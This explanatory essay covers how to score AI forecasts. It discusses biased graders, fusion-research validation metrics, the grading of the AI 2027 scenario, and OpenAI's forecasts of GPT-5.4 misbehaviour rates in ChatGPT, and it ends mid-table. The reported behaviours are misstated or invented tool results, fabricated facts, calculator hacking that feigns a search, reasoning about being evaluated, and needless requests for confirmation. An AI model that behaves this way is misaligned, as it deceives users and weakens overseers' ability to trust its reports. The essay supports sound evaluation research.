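The forecaster whose prediction is closest to θ + *b*, the biased reading, now wins. For example, the earlier grader with no false alarms flagged only 100 of the 200 deceptive replies in every 100,000. A forecaster who predicts 100 will therefore beat one who correctly predicts 200, and checking more replies will only make this wrong result look more certain.

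With two forecasts, the bias changes the winner only when the midpoint between them lies between the true rate and the average reading. Here the midpoint is 150, so the wrong forecaster wins if the grader catches less than 75% of the deception. If the rival forecast had been 20, the midpoint would be 110, and the correct forecaster would win as long as the grader caught more than 55%.

Patton's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a raw grader count used as a proxy for the true rate. The condition may not hold even in finance. Nagata and Oya (2012) argue in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* that one of the most widely used proxies, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within a day, is probably biased.

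Weather forecasters face the same difficulty with probabilities. They usually use *proper* scores, which give a forecaster the best expected result for stating an honest probability. But *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that when observers make mistakes, these scores reward good forecasts of what the observers will record. A forecaster who predicts the weather itself less well can then get a better score. Scores also vary with the quality of the observations, so improvements in observation over the years can hide a real change in forecasting. Replacing a grader between two releases of an AI system could likewise hide a real change in how well the developer predicts its behaviour.

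Ferro's remedy is an "error-corrected" score, whose average is what the forecaster would have received if the truth were known. For yes-or-no labels, one can be built from the grader's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. Code a flag as *z* = 1 and no flag as *z* = 0, and replace *z* in the score by

(*z* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

The Rogan-Gladen correction can be applied to a single reply. If the grader flags half of all deceptive replies and no honest ones, each flagged reply counts as two deceptive replies and each unflagged reply counts as none. This works because any score for a yes-or-no outcome is linear in that outcome.

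The corrected score is noisier than the original, and when a behaviour is rare, the corrected rate sometimes comes out negative. A developer should not round negative rates up to zero, even though no real rate is negative, because rounding raises the low readings and leaves the high ones unchanged, which makes the average too high. Squared error and log loss can both be calculated with a negative corrected rate.

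### Beating a baseline

A *skill score* compares a forecaster's loss with that of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss / baseline's loss).

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. Against a baseline of "no change", Ana's skill is 0.32 on absolute error but −2.1 on log loss above the minimum, because of her miss on extremism. Ben's skill is negative on both measures.

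Noise distorts skill scores even when it preserves the ranking of forecasts. In the earlier example, the forecast of 90 had a squared error of 100 against the truth. If the forecast of 120 is the baseline, with a squared error of 400, the skill is 0.75. Measurement noise raises the average squared errors to 1,000 and 1,300, which lowers the skill to 0.23. A developer who knows the variance of the noise can subtract it from both averages before calculating the skill. Without this correction, a skill near zero could mean that the forecaster is no better than the baseline or that the measurement is too noisy to show an improvement.

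A forecaster can also lower their error without knowing more. Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Forecast verification using information and noise*, criticise the usual weather scores for mixing the effects of bias with forecast uncertainty. ECMWF, the European weather centre that published their work, concludes in its summary, *Separating the signal from the noise*, that "not all reductions in forecast errors represent better predictions". For instance, someone whose forecasts swing too widely can often reduce their squared error by moving them all towards the baseline, without learning anything about which behaviours will change.

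A developer can use a *paired test* to judge whether a forecaster's advantage over a baseline could be luck. The test compares the two within each category, so that hard categories don't favour either side. In a *sign-flip test*, the developer calculates the difference in loss for each category and averages the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The developer therefore recalculates the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The *p*-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the forecaster at least as much as the real average does.

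Ana's log loss is lower than that of "no change" in three of the four categories, by 0.8, 1.2 and 0.03, but higher in the fourth by 9.3. Her average loss is therefore higher, even though she wins more categories. Nine of the 16 possible combinations of signs for these four differences give an average at least as favourable to her as the real one, so *p* is 56%.

With four categories, the forecaster could not have passed the test at the usual 5% level, because even winning all four would give a *p*-value of 1/16, or 6.25%. With five, she could have passed only by winning all five, which would give a *p*-value of about 3%. Williams and colleagues ran such tests over nine categories, which allow 512 combinations, and over 20, which allow about a million. Passing a cruder test that counts only wins would take at least eight wins out of nine, or 15 out of 20, at the 5% level.

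Checking more replies reduces the noise within each category but doesn't add categories. Splitting a category in two may not help much either, because the test treats categories as independent and the two new ones may not be. For example, if a simulation imitates a search tool badly, it could spoil the forecasts for invented results, false citations and unnecessary searches. Three losses to the baseline with that same cause would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. With only a handful of categories, either failing to beat the baseline or beating it narrowly is therefore weak evidence about whether a method has value.

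### Combining different comparisons

A developer may want a single score for comparisons in different units, such as a rate of harassment and a panel's rating of risk. Terry and colleagues proposed a pair of composite scores for this problem in fusion research:

*M*ₛ = Σ *BPSW*/10 and *M*ₙ = *M*ₛ/*n*,

where *n* is the number of comparisons.

For each comparison, *B* is the level of agreement, from 0 to 1. *P* runs from 1 for the highest primacy level to 5 for the lowest, so more direct measurements count for more. *S*, the sensitivity, runs from 1 to 2. *W* keeps repeated measurements from inflating the score. The first measurement of a kind counts fully, the second counts half, the third counts a quarter, and so on.

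The sum *M*ₛ increases with the range of evidence, but many poor matches could add up to a good score. The average *M*ₙ prevents this, but a single excellent match could make it high. Terry and colleagues therefore wanted both to be high. They suggested treating a sum above 10 with an average above 0.7 as good, and a sum of 1 or less with an average below 0.3 as poor.

Both numbers still mix how well a prediction did with how demanding the test was. A perfect match on one very indirect, insensitive measure gives an average of only 0.1, which counts as poor. A later version separates the two. Oliveira, Body and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of edge turbulence codes against the TCV-X21 diverted L-mode reference case*, used it to compare three simulation programs with 45 kinds of measurement from a fusion device in Lausanne. They first divided the differences by their uncertainty, as in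 the last of the five scores above, to get a distance *d*. They then converted *d* into a level of disagreement *R* between 0 and 1:

*R* = ½{tanh[(*d* − 1/*d* − 1)/0.5] + 1}.

This gives about 0.02 when *d* is 1, 0.88 when it is 2, and almost exactly 1 from 3 upwards. The final scores are

χ = Σ *RHS* / Σ *HS* and *Q* = Σ *HS*.

Here χ is the weighted average disagreement, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for no agreement. *Q* measures the quality of the evidence and rises with the number of direct, precise measurements. *H* is one divided by the combined primacy level of the measurement and the prediction.

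The programs matched the measurements poorly, with χ at 0.83 or above, but the comparison drew on a lot of evidence, with *Q* at about 19. An earlier study of a simpler plasma found better agreement, with a χ of 0.45, but on much less evidence, with a *Q* of about 4. Oliveira and colleagues could not feasibly run the repeated simulations needed to estimate the programs' own uncertainty, so they set it to zero. When they instead set it equal to the experimental uncertainty, χ fell to between 0.7 and 0.87.

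*Validation of Hermes-3 turbulence simulations against the TCV-X21 diverted L-mode reference case* (Dudson, Kryjak and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to another program. The composite χ was 0.83 with the magnetic field in one direction and 0.72 with it reversed, while *Q* was about 20 for both. One measure of electrical fluctuations had a *d* of 41.6, but because *R* levels off, it counted hardly more towards χ than a *d* of 3 would have. Readers can see that miss only because the paper reports every comparison along with the composite.

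*S* stands for "sensitivity" in both versions of these formulas, but its meaning differs. Terry and colleagues use it for what earlier sections called responsiveness, and they gave responsive quantities more weight because matching them is harder. Oliveira and colleagues use it for the precision of the comparison, which falls as the uncertainty grows. A quantity that responds strongly but is hard to measure therefore gets a high weight in the first version and a lower one in the second.

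This difference can determine how an AI forecast is judged. Suppose a developer makes three predictions without stating any uncertainty, and underestimates the rate of invented tool results by a factor of six. The primacy levels follow the earlier hierarchy for deception about tools, and the responsiveness ratings are judgements.

| Observable | Level | Forecast | Measured | *R* | Weight by responsiveness (*P* × *S*) | Weight by precision (*H* × *S*) |
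|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool results per 100,000 | 3 | 20 | 120 ± 30 | 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.33 × 0.81 = 0.27 |
| Alignment score out of 100 | 4 | 80 | 81 ± 2 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.25 |
| Panel's risk score out of 10 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.20 × 0.94 = 0.19 |

Weighting by precision gives a χ of 0.27/0.71 = 0.38, so the forecast seems to agree with the measurements more than it disagrees. The same weighted average with the 2008 weights is 6/9 = 0.67, so the forecast seems to disagree more than it agrees. Terry and colleagues' own sum would be 0.3, which counts as poor, but even a perfect forecast of these three observables would score only 0.9, because all three are fairly indirect.

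The developer could also improve the result by adding easy comparisons. Two more alignment scores much like the first, both predicted correctly, would lower χ from 0.38 to 0.22 and raise *Q* from 0.70 to 1.20, although they add little new evidence. The later version has no penalty for repetition. The 2008 weights include one, so with them the disagreement would fall only from 0.67 to 0.57. Registering the list of observables and their weights along with the forecast would stop the developer from choosing them to suit the result.

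## How apparent agreement hides error

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI develops from clumsy agents to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by the end of 2027. The group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but that the measurable quantities had moved at only about 65% of the predicted speed. If that speed continued, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Someone who read only the qualitative grades would have had no reason to expect a delay.

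### Level and change

One of the measurable predictions concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, some of which later proved to have faulty tests. The group predicted that the best score would rise from 72% at the time of the forecast to 85% by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5%, a rise of only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted, or 19% of the gain. Comparing the scores themselves makes the forecast look nearly right, because 74.5% is 88% of the predicted level.

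The predicted level looks accurate because 72 of the 85 points existed before anyone made the forecast. Subtracting the starting value from both the forecast and the result shows the error, and so does comparing the forecast with a baseline of no change.

An independent review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged the same prediction "remarkably close". It cited a score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, three points short and a month late. It also gave Opus 4.1 a score of 80%, where the AI Futures Project gave 74.5%. Developers can raise a score by letting a model try each problem several times and choosing the best attempt, which may explain the difference. The choice between the two scores for Opus 4.1 matters much more for the gain than for the level:

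| | If Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% | If Opus 4.1 scored 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the predicted level | 88% | 94% |
| Share of the predicted gain | 19% | 62% |
| Error of the forecast | 10.5 points | 5 points |
| Error of "no change" | 2.5 points | 8 points |

The forecast does much worse than the baseline with the lower score and better with the higher one. The higher score is a fair comparison only if the 72% came from a test run in a similar way. The share of the gain is also noisier than the share of the level. Here a two-point error in the final score changes the share of the gain by 15 percentage points, and if the group had predicted a gain of only two points, the same error would change it by 100.

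### What goes into the average

The figure of 65% combines predictions about several kinds of progress. When the AI Futures Project averaged within each category and then across categories, it got between 58% and 66%. For the 15 individual predictions, it got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. If those seven averaged 95%, for instance, the other eight would average about 58%.

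The group preferred the lower figures because, it argued, it was most uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing power will make an AI system, so predictions about computing power are weaker evidence of whether AI is on schedule. This is a good reason, and the choice made the group's own forecast look worse. But the choice changes the projected dates considerably. At 84% of the predicted speed, the events of 2027 would run from about May 2027 to mid-2028, starting about seven months earlier and finishing almost a year earlier than at 65%.

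Averaging speeds can also mislead, because averaging times can give the opposite result. Suppose one quantity moves twice as fast as predicted and another moves half as fast. The average speed is 1.25 times the prediction, so progress seems to be ahead. But the first takes half the predicted time and the second takes twice the predicted time, so the average time is also 1.25 times the prediction, and progress seems to be behind. The geometric mean is 1 for both speeds and times, even though both predictions were wrong.

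If an outcome needs every component, the slowest may determine when it arrives. Terry and colleagues suggested that fusion researchers might also build a composite score from a model's *worst* comparisons, to check whether one well-supported discrepancy is enough to reject the model. Applied to the AI Futures Project's own figures, this check would highlight programming scores, which rose at a fifth of the predicted rate. The average of 65% hides that shortfall.

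### Which prediction counts

The AI Futures Project gave two grades to its forecast of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph the group had shared, which contained an error. The forecast was slightly too slow by the first comparison and much too fast by the second.

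The published curve is the fairer test of the group's record, since it is what readers saw. The corrected trajectory is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model again. But the group chose that trajectory from those in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, so a good match doesn't show that the model's typical trajectory was right.

The scenario also differed from what its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the release, says that his median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The group kept the scenario in 2027 partly because he still considered that the most likely single year. From April 2025, it is about 26 months to the middle of 2027 and about 38 to the middle of 2028. If progress ran at a steady 68% of the scenario's speed, the intelligence explosion would therefore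 arrive on his median date. A grade of 65% is close to that pace, so it is consistent with Kokotajlo's median even though it falls well short of the scenario.

Forecasters sometimes revise their estimate of the starting point after making a forecast. AI 2027 included estimates of *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. In February the AI Futures Project graded uplift as behind pace, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025 after a trial with software developers. In an invented example, forecasters believe AI speeds up research by 10% today and predict 20% in a year, but later decide that the true figures were 0% and 10%. Uplift rose by as much as they predicted, but only to the level where they thought it had started. In a reply to a reader, the project said that its grade was "arguably" too harsh for this reason. That is fair for the change in uplift, but the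 original estimate of its level was still wrong. Grading only the change would hide that error, so a grader needs to report both the change and the level.

### When the grade reverses

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress was at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In November, new evidence about uplift from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put reality *ahead* of the scenario. METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

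METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

A quick comparison could have hidden the reversal by making an uplift of 1.7x in November look slightly behind AI 2027's forecast of 1.9x by the end of 2026. The 1.9x applies only to software research, while the 1.7x applies to all AI progress, part of which comes from more computing power. If software research accounted for half of all progress and the other half continued at its old speed, software research would have to run at 2.4x to make the total 1.7x.

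The result of a check also depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its speed did not lastingly change. That argument is much harder to sustain when the company's unreleased models are included. A forecast of steady progress could therefore match every public score and still be wrong about the best models in existence.

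The finding that AI is ahead of the scenario deserves as much caution as the earlier grade of 65%. METR says that much of the evidence it found most informative had several plausible interpretations. It also says that Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, so the five-month lead depends on the central estimate. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 below 50%.

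Testing a forecast on a single set of tasks can also hide a large error. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one forecaster says he had expected the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be around 20 times as long, and he thought a gap well above 100 times was plausible. If his forecast had been tested only on METR's tasks, it could have been exactly right there and this fivefold error would have gone unnoticed.

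### Errors that cancel

As in the earlier plasma example, a simulation can match the flux of particles better than the density fluctuations that help produce it, because its errors partly cancel. Terry and colleagues call this pattern common but not universal.

Ratios can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a developer forecasts that a model's rate of deception will rise from 40 per 100,000 replies to 60 in the next version. A better grader later shows that the rates were 120 and 180. The forecast that deception would rise by half was correct, although both rates were only a third of the true values. Terry and colleagues make this point about the ratio of two heat flows in a plasma. If a plasma model gets the ratio wrong, at least one of the flows must be wrong, but getting the ratio right doesn't validate either flow.

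The AI 2027 grades contain a milder case. The AI Futures Project predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The project also predicted a company valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that until October. In an average of the two, the higher revenue would partly offset the late valuation, making progress look closer to the predicted pace. Listing every comparison with the direction of its error prevents this.

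### Tests that rival theories also pass

In 1976 a fairly simple theory of plasma waves closely matched measurements of their *wavenumber spectrum*, which describes how the strength of the waves varies with their spacing. A decade later a more sophisticated theory matched the spectrum in another device about as well, and in 2006 a far more advanced computer simulation matched it in a third. Terry and colleagues conclude that the spectrum is not a demanding test, especially since the second theory failed to reproduce other features of the same plasma. A researcher in 1976 who checked only the spectrum would have seen no sign that the theory needed replacing.

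Much of AI 2027's first year may have been a similarly weak test. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) assessed the scenario in mid-July 2025 and found agents behind schedule. By then, only about 13% of the time between the scenario's publication and its date for a fully self-improving AI had passed. A participant in the forum thread *sorenj's shortform* remarked that events were still in the part of AI 2027 that was easy to predict. People can expect better coding agents in the meantime whether or not they expect an intelligence explosion.

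Benchmark results may not show who is right about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. It gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and the company Mechanize. Benchmark results are still of some use as a test, because forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 did tend to predict higher scores. A grader can find out how much a result can settle by asking people with opposing views to predict it beforehand. If their predictions are the same, the result can't favour either side.

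Some predictions are easy because they are already true when they are made. AI 2027 describes a company that trains its model to follow a written specification and to be helpful, harmless and honest. The AI Futures Project noted that this was "already true at the time we published" and called it an easy prediction. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions, of which 12 are already true and stay true, and four of the other eight come true. The forecaster scores 80% overall but only 50% on the eight that were open. Someone who predicted no change would also score 80%, by being right about the 12 and about the four developments that didn't happen.

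### Perfect correlation with the wrong rates

Consider these invented forecasts of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool results | 100 | 300 |
| False claims of background work | 30 | 90 |
| Harassment | 10 | 30 |
| Extremism | 2 | 6 |

Like Ben's forecasts in the earlier example, these forecasts correlate perfectly with the measured rates, but each is only a third of the measured rate. A company that would delay a release if it expected more than 200 invented tool results would have gone ahead based on the forecast of 100, and then found 300.

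A developer can expose this kind of error by fitting the line

log(measured) = *a* + *b* × log(forecast).

Forecasts that are right on average should give an *a* near 0 and a *b* near 1. Here *b* is 1 but *a* is log 3, so the measured rates are three times the forecasts.

Correlation can also be high when the errors go in different directions, if the true rates vary widely. Suppose five behaviours have true rates of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 per 100,000, and the forecasts are alternately three times too high and three times too low. The correlation of the logarithms is 0.95. If the true rates are instead 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, with the same multiplicative errors, the correlation falls to 0.67. The forecasts are equally accurate in both cases, but the rates in the second are closer together, so the errors disturb their order more. This is how Williams and colleagues' forecasts for ChatGPT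 could have a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates despite a 21-fold miss on one behaviour. Reporting the multiplicative error for each behaviour, including the largest, makes such misses visible.

Terry and colleagues compared four plasma models with measurements of how the size of turbulent structures changes across a plasma. All four correlated highly with the measurements, even though one clearly had the smallest error and another did poorly. The researchers concluded that reproducing the general trend was not very difficult.

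### What qualitative grades can and cannot catch

Some of AI 2027's claims can't be graded at all. The scenario's fictional company assures the government that its model has been "aligned" so that it will refuse malicious requests. An observer can confirm that real companies make such assurances, but not that a model is aligned. A visible failure could count against the claim, but a year without one might mean only that nobody noticed a problem. AI 2027 acknowledges that researchers can't yet read a model's internals well enough to tell whether it is aligned.

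A grader can replace part of the claim with something measurable, such as how often the model refuses a fixed set of malicious requests, and should leave the rest out of the score. If 15 of 20 predictions can be graded and nine of those are correct, the score is 60%. Counting the five that can't be graded as correct because nothing contradicted them would raise the score to 70%.

Even when there is evidence, a qualitative grade depends on who is judging. AI 2027 predicted that ordinary use would produce no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project listed this as a potential counterexample but left it unresolved, because the prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted and this incident was partly prompted. The State of AI Report advises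 readers to treat its own partial grades "with appropriate suspicion".

Estimating how fast events are moving through a scenario is of little use if they are going in a different direction. The AI Futures Project therefore first checks qualitatively whether the world is roughly following the scenario, and estimates the speed only if it is. Reading the scenario line by line also revealed an error that the average speed does not capture. AI 2027 put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now estimates the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A closer race could change how much time a company spends on safety, however fast benchmark scores rise.

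Predicted events that never happened, and events that the forecast left out, are also hard to express as a speed. *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in an earlier scenario, written in 2021, and then lists exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, when he had expected it in 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had expected mid-2024. A grader can record both as early. But he had also predicted a wave of AI propaganda, which didn't come, and an average speed calculated from the events that did happen would leave it out. A list of his predictions also wouldn't reveal important events that he never mentioned. To find those, a grader has to start from a separate list of what happened and check whether the forecast included each event.

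## Predicting how often a model misbehaves in use

On 6 March 2026, researchers at OpenAI registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways when people used it in ChatGPT. On 21 April they checked the forecasts against what had happened. Some, such as the one for harassment, were further off than a guess of "no change" would have been. Others anticipated large changes that this guess would have missed.

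### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. They take real conversations between users and the current model, pick one user message at random in each, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 to compare the prices of three hotels, GPT-5.4 would receive the conversation up to and including that request and write its own answer.

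An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list and finalise the grader's instructions for every category. The forecast is the share of replies the grader flags. After the release, the researchers run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses any change in the model's behaviour, for better or worse, after a user argues with a bad answer. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

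The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the forecasts cover the other three models, with one forecast per model for each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. Eleven of the categories concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty and shirking, such as a model claiming to have finished a task it hasn't done.

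The researchers compared the forecasts with the "no change" baseline and with a second baseline that used OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their rates in real use, with both on a logarithmic scale. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate in real use from its failure rate on the prompts. This second baseline is fairly weak, because a line has two adjustable numbers and they had only three points to fit. It was also available for only nine categories.

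### Direction and size

In 13 cases, the rate in a category covered by the challenging prompts changed by at least 1.5x from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and the challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

Extremism accounts for three of the five cases in the gap between 12 and 7. None of the models produced any extremist replies to the challenging prompts, so the prompts predicted no change three times and were wrong each time. This is a weakness of the prompts, but it was counted three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases were also retrospective. In the other four, which concerned GPT-5.4, the simulation was right every time and the prompts twice.

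The simulation predicted the wrong direction of change only for forbidden sexual content. It predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the measured rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

A forecast can also correctly predict that a rate will rise but be far off on how much. Between the simulations of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremism rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, an increase of about 60%. In real use it rose from 0.8 to 4.6, nearly sixfold. The earlier rate in real use is uncertain because it represents only about two replies in a sample of 200,000. The later rate is firmer because it represents about 32 replies in 700,000. A company that used the forecast to decide how many reviewers to hire for extremist content would have hired fewer than a third of the number it needed.

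OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that the median error across all 60 forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and measured rates was 0.91. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, barely higher than the 0.87 for the "no change" forecast.

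### The comparison with "no change"

Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than "no change" on average log loss, the score they had registered (*p* = 0.66, sign-flip test). The typical multiplicative error was also similar, with a geometric mean of about 1.75x for the simulation and 1.8x for "no change".

The researchers point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5x, its forecast was closer than "no change" in eight. Among the other nine, it was closer in only three. Large changes are indeed the ones a developer most wants to know about. But before a release, nobody knows which rates will change. A developer can see only where the *forecast* differs from the old rate, and there the record is more mixed. These are the nine categories in which it differed by at least 1.5x, with rates per 100,000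 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04x | 3.2x |
| Reasoning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2x | 4.7x |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0x | 1.6x |
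| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5x | 5.6x |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7x | 1.1x |
| Claims of first-hand experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2x | 1.4x |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x | 1.2x |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x | 3.2x |

The forecast was closer in five cases, and a prediction of "no change" was closer in four. Nine cases are too few to establish a success rate, but a developer had little reason to trust a large predicted change in this release without further evidence. Still, the simulation predicted almost exactly the largest increase in misbehaviour between the two models, a tripling of misstated and invented tool results.

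The average log loss depends mostly on the common behaviours. Compared with a perfect forecast, the simulation's 2.5x error on fabricated facts added about 105 units of log loss per 100,000 replies. Its 21x error on calculator hacking added about 73, and its 3.5x error on extremism added only 2.5. Williams and colleagues wrote that in practice they care more about large multiplicative errors than about absolute ones, but they registered log loss because it suits a statistical test. The test therefore gave little weight to some of the errors they cared about most.

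Three categories largely decided the result. The simulation did better by 97 units on tool results, while "no change" did better by 100 on fabricated facts and by 57 on calculator hacking. The other 17 categories almost cancelled out. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. Dropping a category after seeing the result would be wrong, but this one calls for caution anyway, because OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 system card that the grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, meaning that a relatively large share of its flags are wrong.

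### Where the errors came from

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of the simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they found it in the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a sharp fall in calculator hacking, but the actual rate more than tripled.

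An error like this can have two sources. GPT-5.4's users may have started different kinds of conversation from GPT-5.2's users, or the simulated environment may have differed from the real one, for instance in how the browser worked. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered the openings of its *own* real conversations. The forecast's error is then the product of two ratios:

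forecast / measured = (replies to old openings / replies to new openings) × (replies to new openings / measured).

Each "replies to" term is the rate of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's simulated replies. The first ratio compares rates for the same model and environment, so it shows the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares rates for the same kinds of conversation, so it shows the effect of the environment.

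The two sources of error can cancel out. Suppose the measured rate is 100, and GPT-5.4 misbehaves at a rate of 50 in simulated replies to the new openings and 100 in simulated replies to the old ones. The simulated environment has halved the rate and the older conversations have doubled it, so the forecast is exactly right. If the developer then made the environment realistic without changing the conversations, the forecast would rise to 200 and become less accurate. Williams and colleagues found that the two sources sometimes shifted the forecast in opposite directions in their data. An accurate forecast for one category is therefore weak evidence that the simulation of that category was realistic.

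The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5x instead of 21x. The researchers suspected the main fault was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed it. If they are right, later forecasts should have far fewer extreme misses.

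Differences between conversations may be harder to eliminate. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives the model, rather than from users. Williams and colleagues had drawn openings from a long period to cover more situations, but concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

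A developer can remove some of the environment's effect by comparing simulations of two models. GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 in simulated conversations and 56.0 in real use, so the simulation underestimated the real rate. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, or 3% lower. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. The measured rate was 63.4, much closer to this forecast than to the simulated rate of 36.5.

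The adjustment works only if the simulation distorts both models' behaviour in the same way. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, it makes the forecast worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the measured rate was 11.4. Across the nine categories for which Williams and colleagues published both simulated rates, it lowers the typical error only slightly, from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

### How the forecasts changed after registration

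The researchers filed their first forecasts on the Open Science Framework, a public site where scientists register studies. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, measurement window, hypotheses and scoring rule. GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by then, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The site's records can confirm when the team filed the forecasts, but not whether anyone had seen the outcomes beforehand.

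The researchers state that they first registered on 6 March, before the release. But they also say their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after the release, which would put the release on 5 March. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy. It makes little difference to the result, since the window opened about a week after they registered.

After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. One was the miscopied rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2, which they had recorded as 74 instead of 267.7. The other was an error in how they had calculated the challenging-prompts forecasts, which made that rival look weaker than it was. The comparisons came out as follows at each stage:

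| Forecasts | Average log loss compared with "no change" | Average log loss compared with challenging prompts |
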